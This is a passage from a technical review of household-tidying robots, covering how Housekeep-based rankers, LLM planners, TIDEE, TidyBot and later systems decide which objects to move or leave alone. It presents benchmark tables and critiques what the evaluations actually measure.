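Kant and colleagues replaced parts of the system with perfect versions to see which part caused the failures. In each table cell, the first number is for object types the ranker saw in training and the second is for unfamiliar types.

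| Judging placements | Finding objects | Episode success | Object success | Soft object success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Complete map | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| True labels | Own exploration | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Learned ranker | Complete map | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.44 / 0.32 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 0.42 |
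| Learned ranker | Own exploration | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.35 |

Errors in judging where objects belong reduced success more than imperfect exploration did. A robot that had the true labels but had to explore for itself completely restored about a third of the houses, while one with a complete map and the learned ranker almost never did. The rate is so low because every object has to be right. If each object has a 44% chance of ending up in the right place, the chance that four objects all do is $0.44^4$, or about 4%, which matches the result for familiar objects.

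The efficiency scores come closest to isolating needless and mistaken moves. With the true labels, efficiency stayed at 1.00 even when the robot explored for itself, so its only failures were objects it didn't get to. With the learned ranker and a complete map, efficiency on unfamiliar objects fell to 0.42. Most likely, about half of the objects the robot handled either ended up in the wrong place or should have stayed where they were, though some of the loss could come from moving the same object more than once.

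The soft scores also indicate that some of the objects the robot had to tidy would not count as misplaced in every household. When the robot had the true labels but explored for itself, most of the objects counted as failures were misplaced ones still in their starting places. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that 20% to 30% of participants considered those starting places correct.

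### Two opposite selection failures

The episode traces mentioned earlier show the full system failing in two opposite ways. In some episodes the robot had seen every misplaced object by around the halfway point but moved nothing, and in others it moved only objects that were already correctly placed.

Both failures come from comparing a place's score with the threshold $s_L$. In the idle episodes, the messy places scored above the threshold, and in the others, good places scored below it. Raising the threshold would make the robot tidy more of the mess but also move more objects that were already in good places, while lowering it would do the reverse. Only a ranker that better separates good places from bad ones can reduce both errors at once. Kant and colleagues also conclude that better recognition of misplaced objects could improve performance drastically.

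*LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to estimate the probability that each object is misplaced. It then finds new places for the few objects with the highest probabilities, instead of using a fixed threshold. This limits how many objects the robot can disturb, but a robot that always moved the top few would also move objects in a house where nothing was misplaced.

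### Training a language model on the same labels

*LLM-Personalize* (Han, McInroe and colleagues, 2024) replaced Housekeep's ranker and threshold with a large language model. The robot keeps a running list of the rooms, receptacles and objects it has seen, and passes it as text to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The model returns a plan with steps such as going to a pan, picking it up and placing it on a counter. It gets no definition of "misplaced" and has to choose which objects to move.

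Han and colleagues trained the model in two stages, imitation and self-training. In the first, they wrote a program with access to the correct labels, recorded it exploring and moving one misplaced object at a time, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the recordings. In the second, the model made its own plans in practice episodes. A plan received a reward of +1 if it put an object in a correct place and −1 if it picked up one that was already in a correct place. They fine-tuned the model on the plans with positive rewards and then repeated the process.

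They measured success as a net improvement:

$$
\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{correct at end} - \text{correct at start}}{\text{misplaced at start}}
$$

A robot that disturbs more objects than it puts in the right place gets a negative score. The table gives the results as percentages for test episodes in four Housekeep scenes. LLM-Planner is the same system before training.

| System | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
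|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Planner | −3.6 | −9.8 | −4.0 | −30.2 |
| After imitation | 17.6 | 12.6 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| After two rounds of self-training | 29.6 | 25.2 | 43.3 | 20.4 |

LLM-Planner made all four scenes messier on average. Han and colleagues tested two other existing planners, SayCan and SayPlan, which also scored zero or below on every test set. The researchers found that the negative scores often came from moving correctly placed objects to wrong places. So GPT-3.5's general knowledge about homes was not enough to choose safely which objects to move.

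Training clearly helped, although the estimates are rough because each scene had only five test tasks, each run five times. The gains also carried over to a different house. A model trained in scene 4 scored 42.4% in scene 3, almost as much as a model trained in scene 3. Imitation also taught the model to use full object names and produce steps the robot could carry out, so some of the improvement had little to do with household norms.

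It is harder to say how much the model learned about leaving things alone. The −1 reward for disturbing a correctly placed object gave the model no direct signal against doing so, because the researchers discarded those plans and trained only on ones with positive rewards. They also discarded plans that sensibly left everything in place, which earned 0. The model could learn restraint only indirectly, from examples in which the objects that moved were misplaced. The net score doesn't resolve this either, because it combines repairs and disturbances. In a house with five misplaced objects, repairing three and disturbing one gives 40%, the same as repairing two and disturbing none.

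The model also did not learn anyone's personal preferences. Han and colleagues motivate the system with two households, one that keeps a coffee mug on the dining table and one that keeps it in a kitchen cabinet. But their rewards come from Housekeep's pooled labels, which are the same for both households.

### Recovering individual habits

The survey itself contains more variety than its labels. Iyer, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks*, went back to the individual rankings. No participant had answered about every object, so they filled the gaps with collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films to people on the basis of what similar viewers liked. Each participant $u$ and each placement $i$, meaning an object on a particular receptacle in a particular room, gets a short list of numbers, $\gamma_u$ and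 $\gamma_i$. Their product predicts how highly that person would rate that placement:

$$
f(u,i) = \gamma_u \cdot \gamma_i
$$

In two of the resulting profiles, one person wants a mug in the kitchen, preferably on the counter or in the sink, and the other wants it in the living room, on the table or a shelf. Iyer and colleagues had a real Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, deliver the mug according to each profile. They give no success rates for these runs.

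Their selection rule replaces Housekeep's threshold with a ranking, treating an object as misplaced if its current location is not among its ten most likely. A mug in an acceptable but not ideal place can therefore stay there. But the cutoff is ten for every object, regardless of how many reasonable places it has, so a tool that belongs in only a few places could be left in its tenth most likely location.

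Guessing one person's choice remains difficult even for much stronger language models. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, turned Housekeep into a multiple-choice test. They built one artificial user, who wants each type of object on the type of receptacle that survey participants most often called correct. Each question offers eight receptacles. One is the user's choice, up to four others are acceptable to the participants, and the rest are unacceptable.

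Without information about the user, four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, averaged 28.0% accuracy. Picking at random from all eight options would give 12.5%, and picking at random from the acceptable ones would give at least 20%. The models may therefore know roughly where things can go but not which acceptable place this user prefers. TidyBot, a system that turns a person's examples into general rules, reached 35.5%. Hyk and Saisubramanian's own system, CLIPR, which asks the user questions and writes rules based on the answers, reached 47.8%.

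These numbers cover only where an object should go, because the questions don't include a separate decision about whether to leave it where it is. A model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to identify which objects in a house need moving.

### From "usually kept elsewhere" to "should be moved"

Housekeep's robot infers that an object should move if people usually keep such objects somewhere else. The benchmark can't test this inference, because it defines a misplaced object as one that people usually keep elsewhere. The earlier *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (2020) also counts an object's position as wrong if it differs from the typical tidy one.

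This inference has some merit. The survey's Before column directly covers places where people leave things in a messy house, so it contains some evidence about selection. The inference is also reasonable in the situation Kant and colleagues describe, a house after a big party, with dirty dishes on the table and cups on the couch. Everyone has finished with these objects, so most people would want them cleared away. For a hammer on a sofa, the majority's view is probably a good guide in almost any home.

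In an occupied home, the inference also requires that the household shares the majority's habits and that nobody has left the object out on purpose. The survey covers neither condition. Participants did not say whether somebody was using the object, planned to come back to it, or had put it out as a reminder. Suppose a novel lying on a sofa has been forgotten six times out of ten, and somebody is halfway through it the other four times. A robot that always returns it to the bookshelf will be wrong four times out of ten, even if every participant correctly said that novels belong on bookshelves. More participants or a better ranker would not reduce these errors.

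The instruction to assume clean objects causes a similar problem. It makes the answers more consistent, but it leaves out whether an object is dirty, which often decides what a person would do with it. A robot that follows the survey literally would have reason to move a dirty plate from the sink to the cabinet.

The right place for an object can also depend on what somebody is about to do. In one RobotAgentBench task, by Mao and colleagues, the robot helps a person get ready to go out. In their example, a water bottle and a glasses case belong in an open bag, and Emma, who will be working away from home for the day, also needs her wallet and power bank. People surveyed about tidy houses would probably put most of these things in a kitchen or a drawer. Mao and colleagues instead give the robot a written record of the household's own arrangements, and the robot is meant to leave objects that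 are already packed in the bag.

Even people who are just tidying up have reasons other than convention for where they put things. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room and then rated statements about how they had decided. The study distinguishes four considerations: whether an object fits the space, whether it is easy to reach in daily use, whether it is near things it goes with, and whether other people would expect to find it there. Housekeep's labels come closest to the last of these. A person who keeps a frying pan on the stove because they use it every morning may know that most people would put it in a cabinet.

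A robot can also treat an unusual location as a reason to ask. The robot in *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (2020) has a record of where its user prefers to keep things. If it fetches an object from somewhere else, it tells the user and asks which of the two places they now prefer. When it notices other objects out of place, it looks for a likely explanation, such as a child having moved them, and returns them only if the user allows it. This protects a deliberate choice that a robot following the majority label would undo. But asking takes the user's time, and a robot that relied on the survey to decide when to ask would have many questions, since even when most participants called a place correct, about a third considered it wrong.

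## Judging from images whether an object should be moved

People who answered survey questions about mugs had no particular mug in mind and assumed a clean one. A camera shows a specific mug, which may be half full of coffee and next to an open laptop. Systems that work from images can use such details to decide what to move. Early systems learned to spot objects that looked out of place, while later ones collect information about each object and reason about how to treat it.

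### Learning to spot an object that is out of place

*TIDEE* describes a robot that tidies simulated rooms in AI2-THOR, the simulator also used for RoomR. The robot has never seen the rooms before and has no record of how they should look. It relies on color images, depth readings, and what it learned from other simulated houses.

To create training data, the researchers took rooms as AI2-THOR's designers had furnished them and treated those arrangements as tidy. Their software then moved some of the portable objects, such as apples, books and laptops, each to a random spot, where it either dropped the object or pushed it in a random direction. The simulator's physics determined where the object came to rest. The researchers made 8,000 messy rooms for training, 200 for validation and 100 for testing. They counted an object as out of place if the software had moved it, and as in place otherwise.

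This method produces many labels without human effort, but every displaced object in the data was misplaced at random. The detector therefore never learns that an object can be away from its usual place for a good reason, such as a novel left on the sofa to finish after dinner. The researchers acknowledge that random mess may not resemble the mess people make.

TIDEE's detector has a visual part and a language part. The visual part extends an object-recognition network so that it also judges whether each object is in or out of place. The language part describes the object's surroundings in sentences, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa," and uses BERT, an early language model, to classify the description as plausible or not. TIDEE combines the features from both parts to decide whether the object is out of place.

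The table gives the detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the object's true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Detector | Out-of-place objects | In-place objects |
|---|---|---|
| Images and language | 38.9 | 53.6 |
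| Images only | 37.2 | 52.8 |
| Language only | 16.7 | 33.8 |
| Language only, given true positions and labels | 85.2 | 96.2 |

Adding language to images barely helped. The last row suggests that perception was the main obstacle, since a few sentences describing which objects were on or next to each other were nearly enough once the positions and labels were correct. But this is partly because the mess was easy to recognize. An object thrown at random often lands somewhere odd, whereas a mug someone left on a coffee table looks much like a mug in a tidy room.

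The sentences also contain only spatial relationships, so a full mug and an empty one in the same spot get the same description. The visual part could in principle tell them apart, but it wouldn't learn to treat them differently, because the training labels depend only on whether the software moved the object.

### Choosing a new place and finding it

Once TIDEE has picked up an out-of-place object, it uses a memory graph to help choose a type of receptacle. The graph contains every object in five of the 20 training houses, each with its type and visual features, and its links record spatial relationships such as "above" and "supported by". The visual features let the system distinguish objects of the same type, such as a tall lamp, which often stands on the floor, and a short one, which usually stands beside a bed.

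The robot also builds a graph that links the object it is holding to everything in the current room, and links the room's contents to objects of the same type in memory. A neural network passes information along these links and predicts a receptacle, such as a coffee table. The researchers trained the network on the other 15 houses, using each object's original receptacle as the correct answer.

If the robot has already seen a coffee table, it goes there. Otherwise, a search network uses the robot's 3D map to predict where in the room a coffee table is likely to be. In a separate test of finding objects, a robot using this network succeeded in 72.4% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for one that chose unvisited locations at random. After placing the object, TIDEE repeats the process until it detects nothing out of place.

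Because an object can have many sensible places, the researchers evaluated the results by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose the more plausible of two positions for the same object.

| Alternative to TIDEE's placement | Evaluators who preferred TIDEE (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common receptacle for that type of object | 54.3 |
| TIDEE without the memory graph | 54.3 |
| Place suggested directly by the search network | 57.7 |
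| First receptacle found by random exploration | 64.6 |
| The object's position in the messy room | 92.1 |
| The designers' original position | 34.0 |

The memory graph gave TIDEE only a small advantage over using the most common receptacle. TIDEE's placements were still quite good, since even a perfect system would be expected to score only about 50% against the designers' original positions.

These comparisons mainly test the choice of destination, because the first four alternatives use the same out-of-place detector as TIDEE and differ only in where they put an object after deciding to move it. The comparison with the messy room shows that moving an object was usually better than leaving it, but the objects had been thrown across the room, so their positions were easy to improve on. None of the percentages measures how many correctly placed objects TIDEE disturbed.

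### Changing the standard with one sentence

AI2-THOR's designers often put alarm clocks on desks, but a household may not share their tastes. To see whether an instruction could change the detector's judgment, the researchers trained the detector a little longer on the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk", paired with the label "out of place". They then tested it on three alarm clocks on desks in unfamiliar rooms. Its confidence that the clocks were out of place rose from 0.08 to 0.73, from 0.10 to 0.62, and from 0.12 to 0.76.

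This directly changes which objects are selected, and the owner would not have to photograph anything to make the change. But the evidence is thin. The test used the same relationship the researchers had just trained on, and the three scores do not measure whether the detector also became more likely to flag other things on desks. Such an instruction also covers every alarm clock on every desk. Because the descriptions contain only spatial relationships, an owner could not use one to protect a clock they are halfway through repairing.

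### Looking more closely before deciding

Kwon and colleagues designed their system for cases like the Lego sports car on the messy desk, where the right action depends on the particular object. The system uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to generate questions and make the decision. It uses InstructBLIP, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input), to answer the questions from photographs.

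The process starts with a list of the objects on the desk. For each object, GPT-4 reasons about the considerate way to tidy it, then generates a yes-or-no question whose answer would help it decide. For the car, it reasons that a toy should be put away but a model somebody built should stay on display, so its question is whether the car is made of Lego.

A bag hides part of the car, so the first photograph may not contain the answer. GPT-4 chooses a closer view from the front, back, left, right or top. The robot takes the picture, InstructBLIP answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the system adds the answer to its notes. The system can repeat these steps to learn more. GPT-4 then chooses from a list of ways to tidy the object, and in this case chooses to leave the car as it is.

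Kwon and colleagues tested this on MessySurfaces, a dataset of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, 45 of them office desks. Participants photographed each surface and took five close-ups of each object. A language model then wrote five possible states for each object and a matching action for each state. For a cup, the action for "clean and empty" is to leave it alone, for "filled with a beverage" to put it on a coaster, and for "chipped or cracked" to throw it away. Five annotators chose the best option for each object, and the majority answer counted as correct.

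MessySurfaces tests selection, since its list of actions was meant to include leaving the object as it is. But each state is paired with an action, so much of the decision comes down to recognizing the state. A person who wanted every clean, empty cup back in the cupboard would have no suitable option. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between tidying an object that should have stayed and leaving one that needed attention.

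On average, the full system was 12.9 percentage points more accurate than three simpler versions on MessySurfaces, and 15 points more accurate in a test with a real robot arm.

| Simpler version | Gain on MessySurfaces (points) | Gain on the robot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks no questions and takes no close-ups | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Asks plain factual questions, such as the cup's color | 5 | 13.5 |
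| Asks questions but uses only the photograph of the whole surface | 6 | 18 |
| Average | 12.9 | 15 |

The MessySurfaces average depends heavily on the first comparison, the only one of the three that was statistically significant. The results give good evidence that gathering more information helps, but much weaker evidence that considerate questions beat factual ones or that close-ups beat the original photograph. These gains are also averages over two setups, in one of which a person answered the questions instead of InstructBLIP.

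The robot test used only 11 objects on two surfaces, including the Lego car, a simpler block structure and a partly built train set. A gain of 13.5 points therefore equals about one and a half objects. Kwon and colleagues chose objects for which the right action was clear, and told the robot where each object was.

People judged that they could answer 35.5% more of the questions from a close-up at the angle GPT-4 had chosen than from the photograph of the whole surface. The close-ups helped InstructBLIP less, raising its accuracy from 52.0% to 56.3%. It reached 56.7% when it always saw the object from the front, so having GPT-4 choose the angle made little difference to its accuracy.

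Even a person who could see every photograph sometimes disagreed with the majority of annotators. In one case, that person would have left a slightly dusty keyboard alone, while most annotators wanted it cleaned. Kwon and colleagues took questions that this person and the system had both answered wrongly in the same way, and added a sentence about the owner's preferences to the prompt. This corrected six of the seven answers they tested. Some of the added sentences nearly stated the answer, such as one about leaving cups that don't look dirty, but the result fits the idea that a better view cannot show what an owner considers dirty.

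The system also avoids asking whether an object is currently being used, which is one of the most useful questions for a tidying robot. GPT-4's instructions rule out that question and limit it to ones that a photograph can answer, so it can ask only about visible signs of use instead. In the example accompanying the instructions, it asks whether a charging cable is connected to a device, because a cable in use should stay where it is.

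### How well current models recognize what to leave alone

Models have improved greatly since Kwon and colleagues ran their tests. *MessyNav*, whose robot clears obstacles from its path, tests three recent models on 217 objects in 100 real photographs. The models had to decide whether the robot should move each object, and were told to leave anything fragile, unstable, expensive, hard to replace or carefully arranged. Loose toy blocks may be fine to push aside, for example, but not a child's finished construction. The robot can move an extension cord in its packaging but should leave one that is plugged in.

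Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged 87.1% of the objects correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 86.2%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 85.7%. The best and worst of these scores differ by three objects. A system that gave every object of the same type the same label scored between 66% and 69%, even though its list of types came from the test photographs. Judging objects individually therefore raised accuracy by about 18 points. In one photograph, the type-based system labeled a cart carrying glassware and a suitcase with a "fragile" sticker as movable. MessyNav got both right.

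Since 57% of the objects should have stayed put, a robot that touched nothing would have scored 57%, compared with the 87% here. The researchers also deliberately included difficult objects, and one expert who knew the robot's abilities supplied all the labels. The labels combine what the robot *can* move with what it *should* move, so recognizing that a tree is immovable counts as much as recognizing that a child's construction should be left alone. The test was also about clearing a path, so a vase on the floor would probably count as something to avoid, even if its owner wanted it back on the sideboard.

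When the robot made this judgment in a separate step before planning, it reached its goal without an unsafe action in 10 of 15 real scenes, compared with six when one model planned directly from the image. The advantage was smaller in a larger test that assessed only the plans, at 62.4% against 55.4%. At night, direct planning did better, with 44.2% against 29.2%. The researchers suspect that poor light hides the small details the judgments depend on.

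Recognizing a reason for caution doesn't guarantee cautious behavior either. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) introduces a simulated test in which models control a robot in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognizes a household risk but fails to act safely when controlling the robot. A tidying robot might similarly describe a jigsaw correctly as unfinished and still sweep it into the box. Mistakes like this would be harder to test for, because no standard covers which objects a family wants left in place. The hazards in the paper's scenes come from safety standards and insurance surveys, and the simulator can check for them automatically.

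### Waiting until nobody is at the desk

The desk-cleaning robot in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* waits while someone is at the workstation, which is one sign that the objects there are in use. Its software, Thea, lets a language model operate the robot by calling tools, one of which monitors a scene until a condition is true. In this episode, the robot does nothing until the tool detects that nobody is at the workstation and objects remain on the desk.

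When the person leaves, the robot checks its tidying rules and throws away only an empty juice bottle. The items it leaves alone include some whose state is uncertain. Before picking up the bottle, it messages the user to explain what it will do, but it doesn't wait for a reply.

Waiting prevents the robot from clearing a desk while somebody is working there, but an empty chair does not show that the person has finished. They may have gone to make tea, and a half-finished jigsaw is unattended most of the time. In this episode, the written rules and the decision to leave uncertain items alone probably protected the owner's things more than waiting did.

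The episode is a single demonstration, so it gives no error rate. Thea uses a separate model to check whether its actions worked, and that model judged 93.3% of 90 test situations correctly. But the model doesn't check whether an object should have been moved, so it would count it as a success if the robot threw away a bottle that somebody wanted to keep.

Written rules can make a large difference to a model's choices. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested language models on 9,000 short descriptions of everyday scenes. Each contained an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the plate", and the model had to work out which object the speaker meant. The answer depended on a social norm, such as not cleaning something that somebody is using.

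GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, chose correctly in 59.6% of the scenes. When Abrams and colleagues added a list of the norms to the prompt, its accuracy rose to 99.6%. The average across 12 models rose from 44.1% to 70.5%. Much of GPT-4.1's difficulty was evidently in working out which norm applied, because it followed the norms almost perfectly once it had them.

A robot in a home would face a harder problem. The descriptions stated the relevant facts, so the models didn't have to see them, and the list contained exactly the norms used to build the scenes. The evidence on objects in use is also limited, because Abrams and colleagues generated all the scenes from 51 that people had checked, and only two of those involved this norm. In 65% of the answers to those two, people chose only the object the norm predicted, and in another 24% they chose it along with others.

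### What a photograph leaves out

A picture is good evidence of an object's physical condition. It can show that a cup is cracked, that somebody has joined hundreds of pieces together, or that a bottle is empty. Intentions, ownership and plans only sometimes leave visible traces, and the same trace can have several explanations.

| Object | What a close view can show | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
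| Mug | There is still coffee in it | Whether somebody is coming back to drink it |
| Jigsaw | Half of the picture is complete | Whether the family has given up on it |
| Phone | It is connected to a charger | Who needs it, and when |
| Crumpled receipt | The shop, date and price | Whether somebody needs it for a refund |

The receipt is the hardest to protect because it looks like trash. MessyNav's instruction to avoid anything hard to replace would cover it in principle, but the robot can follow that instruction only if it knows that somebody needs the receipt, which a sharper image would not show. The jigsaw is easier to protect because the completed part shows that somebody has worked on it. Leaving it alone is a sensible default, even if the family has lost interest in it.

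A robot needs information from more than one moment to infer who owns an object. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that remembers who has handled each object, which people and objects it has seen together, and where. When somebody asks who owns a mug, a language model searches those memories and infers an answer. It does this each time it is asked, so the answer can change if the mug gets a new owner. *Whose Is This?* (2026) combines contextual evidence with questions to the user, and allows an object to have several owners. Either approach could help a robot return a mug to its owner's desk, but the robot would still need to find out whether the owner has finished with it.

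Mao and colleagues give their robot written household records of where objects belong. In their room-tidying task, the robot is supposed to leave alone any object that is already in its recorded place, so it needs the camera only to identify each object and its current location. This works for lasting arrangements, such as the drawer where the notebook belongs, but not for a notebook that somebody has put on the table because they need it in ten minutes.

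*Robots That Take Initiative* includes such short-term plans in its test by simulating the residents with a language model. In one example, the robot moves a laptop to the sofa during breakfast, although the resident planned to take it to the desk at 07:40. The simulated resident can correct the robot, go along with the change, or skip the planned step. A photograph of the laptop at breakfast would not show what the resident planned to do with it next.

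The residents' reactions don't always show what they wanted. The language model is instructed to minimize the resident's effort, so a resident who will soon need the laptop at the desk has little reason to put it back first. Real people often behave the same way. A robot that treated every uncorrected move as a success could learn to keep moving things that their owners would have preferred it to leave alone.

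## Turning one person's examples into rules

A person can also simply tell the robot where a few things go and let it work out the rest. Early systems filled the gap with data from other people. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, asked 1,284 people whether they would keep pairs of groceries, such as pasta and rice, on the same shelf. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. They then used collaborative filtering, the technique that Iyer and colleagues later applied to Housekeep's survey, to predict person $j$'s answer about pair $i$:

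$$
\hat{r}_{ij} = \mu + b_i + b_j + s_i \cdot t_j
$$

Here $\mu$ is the average answer, $b_i$ measures how readily people in general put that pair together, $b_j$ measures how readily this person puts things together, and the last term represents the person's particular taste. With 20 known answers from a new person, the predictions reached an F-score of 0.63 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.45 for predicting everyone's average answer.

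The robot then divides the groceries among the shelves so that pairs with high ratings stay together. It can't always satisfy every preference, because someone may want pasta next to both rice and tomato sauce but not the rice next to the sauce. When 16 people rated every pair among 11 objects, only five accepted the resulting shelves without changes.

Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, condensed a person's habits into a preference vector, a short list of numbers. Their system, NeatNet, treats a tidy scene as a graph in which every object is linked to every other. One neural network turns the graph into the vector, and a second uses the vector to predict a position for each object. Because the vector is short, it can capture only broad habits. On a dining table, for example, the vectors of left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters. Kapelyukh and Johns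 trained NeatNet on 67 people's arrangements and tested it on eight others, who rated its placement of unfamiliar objects 8.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.0 for the best alternative.

Both systems need arrangements or ratings from many people before they can help a new person. They also assign a place to every object they receive, so neither can learn that somebody wants an object left alone.

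### From four placements to one rule

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a large language model instead of other people's data. The model already has general knowledge about objects, such as that beige is a light color and that socks are clothing, so it can generalize from a handful of examples without further training.

In the paper's main illustration, a person puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The system lists the objects and receptacles, then writes each placement as a line of Python code, such as `pick_and_place("yellow shirt", "drawer")`. The prompt ends with an unfinished code comment, `# Summary:`, which the model completes by saying that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored ones in the closet. Wu and colleagues chose this format because language models train on a lot of code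 and software can easily read the output.

A second prompt contains the summary, a list of new objects, and the receptacles. The model completes the placement commands, putting black socks and navy socks in the closet and a white shirt and a beige shirt in the drawer. This prompt does not include the person's original examples, so the model cannot use details that the summary left out.

*Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that work from language, calls this kind of summarizing inductive reasoning. As with any induction, the examples fit more than one rule. They didn't include dark socks, and a person who keeps all their socks in the drawer and sorts only their shirts by color could have given the same four. The model's rule that color mattered for socks too was therefore a guess. When it placed the new clothes without first summarizing the examples, it put the dark socks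 in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet.

On a physical robot, the summary also helps with recognition. Another prompt extracts the categories from it, in this case light-colored clothing and dark-colored clothing. These become the labels for CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. If $C$ is the set of categories, CLIP assigns a photograph $I$ to the category

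$$
c = \underset{k \in C}{\arg\max}\; \cos\big(f(I), g(k)\big)
$$

where $f$ and $g$ convert the picture and the label into lists of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar those lists are. The robot doesn't need to know that it is looking at a navy sock, only that dark-colored clothing is the closest match.

CLIP classified objects much more accurately when it had a short list of labels. On 222 close-up photographs from the robot trial, it was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the categories from the summaries, 70.7% among the names of all the objects in the scene, and 52.3% among the object names from every scene.

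### How well the rules generalize

To test the rules without a robot, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, and each receptacle has two example placements and two unseen ones, for a total of 672 of each kind. The researchers calculated accuracy for each scenario and averaged the results. Choosing receptacles at random would score roughly 30%.

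| How the system places unseen objects | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language model with common sense alone | 45.6 |
| Same receptacle as the closest example in WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word relationships | 67.5 |
| Same receptacle as the most similar example, according to RoBERTa | 77.8 |
| Language model with examples but no summary | 78.5 |
| Same receptacle as the most similar example, according to CLIP | 83.7 |
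| Language model with its own summary | 91.2 |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5 |

Without personal examples, the model's common-sense choices were generally reasonable but right less than half the time, because the scenarios include many different preferences. Adding the examples raised accuracy by 33 points, and summarizing them first added another 13.

The last row shows that the model placed nearly everything correctly when it had a good summary, so most of its mistakes came from writing the summary rather than applying it. The model also put only 91.8% of the example objects in the right place, even though the person had already specified where each one went. A program that looked up the examples would have scored 100%, so summarizing made the system less reliable on these objects, although it improved its guesses about new ones.

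The scenarios cover several ways of sorting, and many use more than one. The table compares three of the methods, with accuracy in percent.

| Sorting criterion | Scenarios | Examples only | CLIP similarity | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category (clothes here, toys there) | 86 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 91.0 |
| Subcategory (shirts apart from other clothes) | 31 | 77.0 | 84.7 | 90.1 |
| Attribute (plastic here, metal there) | 27 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 85.6 |
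| Function (winter clothes here, summer clothes there) | 24 | 75.7 | 85.5 | 93.9 |
| Several categories together (books and toys on one shelf) | 17 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 |

Summaries helped with every sorting criterion, and helped most when objects were sorted by function. A method based on overall similarity tends to put a winter coat with a summer jacket, while a rule can specify the difference that matters. Summaries did worst when objects were sorted by attribute, perhaps because an object has many attributes and a few examples may not show which one the person had in mind.

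Wu and colleagues also asked 40 people from their own institutions to compare the summary method with CLIP similarity, the strongest alternative that didn't use a language model. Each participant saw the examples for 24 scenarios and chose which method's new placements fit the examples better. Across 960 judgments, participants preferred the summary method 46.9% of the time and CLIP similarity 19.1%, and considered them equal 34.1% of the time. In scenarios that involved function, they preferred the summary method 60.0% of the time and CLIP similarity 11.2%. CLIP similarity made some obvious mistakes in those scenarios, such as storing dress pants with sweatpants.

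The participants judged whether placements followed somebody else's examples, not how they would arrange their own homes or whether they would want the objects moved. Their choices agreed with the benchmark's answers 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if ties count as agreement. This is good evidence that the benchmark's answers are reasonable readings of its examples.

Real habits are often less orderly than these scenarios, each of which has a rule to find. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduced PARSEC, a benchmark built from 72 people's choices. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) reports that a version of TidyBot scored only 0.44 on it.

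### Results with newer models

The 91.2% came from text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Of the other language models Wu and colleagues tried, all from the same period, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 83.2%, while its text-davinci-002 and Google's PaLM 540B both scored 75.7%. The older OpenAI models more often wrote summaries that just listed the example objects, which helped little with new ones. How well the method works therefore depends heavily on the model, and current models are far stronger than these.

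No published test seems to repeat the whole experiment with current models, but three later studies cover parts of it. Li and colleagues ran their scene-graph system, which uses the newer GPT-4V, on the same benchmark. The system treats the example placements as part of the room's context instead of summarizing them into rules. Averaged over objects and sorting criteria, it scored 91.4%, compared with 90.7% for TidyBot's original results. The scores are close, but because both the model and the method differ, they don't show how much GPT-4V would have improved TidyBot itself.

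*From Templates to Natural Language* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tested open models on the 96 scenarios but gave them instructions written by people, so it covers only the step of applying a rule, on which the 2022 model already scored 97.5%. The best open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, placed 82% of unseen objects correctly, and 95% after extra training on instructions for arranging colored shapes on a grid. Several other models scored zero, which looks more like output in the wrong format than bad judgment about where things belong.

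The most recent comparison, by Hyk and Saisubramanian, raises doubts about whether summaries still help. They gave four recent models three tests: their multiple-choice version of Housekeep, described earlier; AmbiK, which consists of ambiguous kitchen requests; and Mobile Manipulation, which involves choosing which item to fetch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models.

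| Test | No information about the user | Examples with answers | TidyBot-style summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | 50.3 | 82.8 | 75.3 |
| Housekeep | 28.0 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| Mobile Manipulation | 30.8 | 27.4 | 31.0 |

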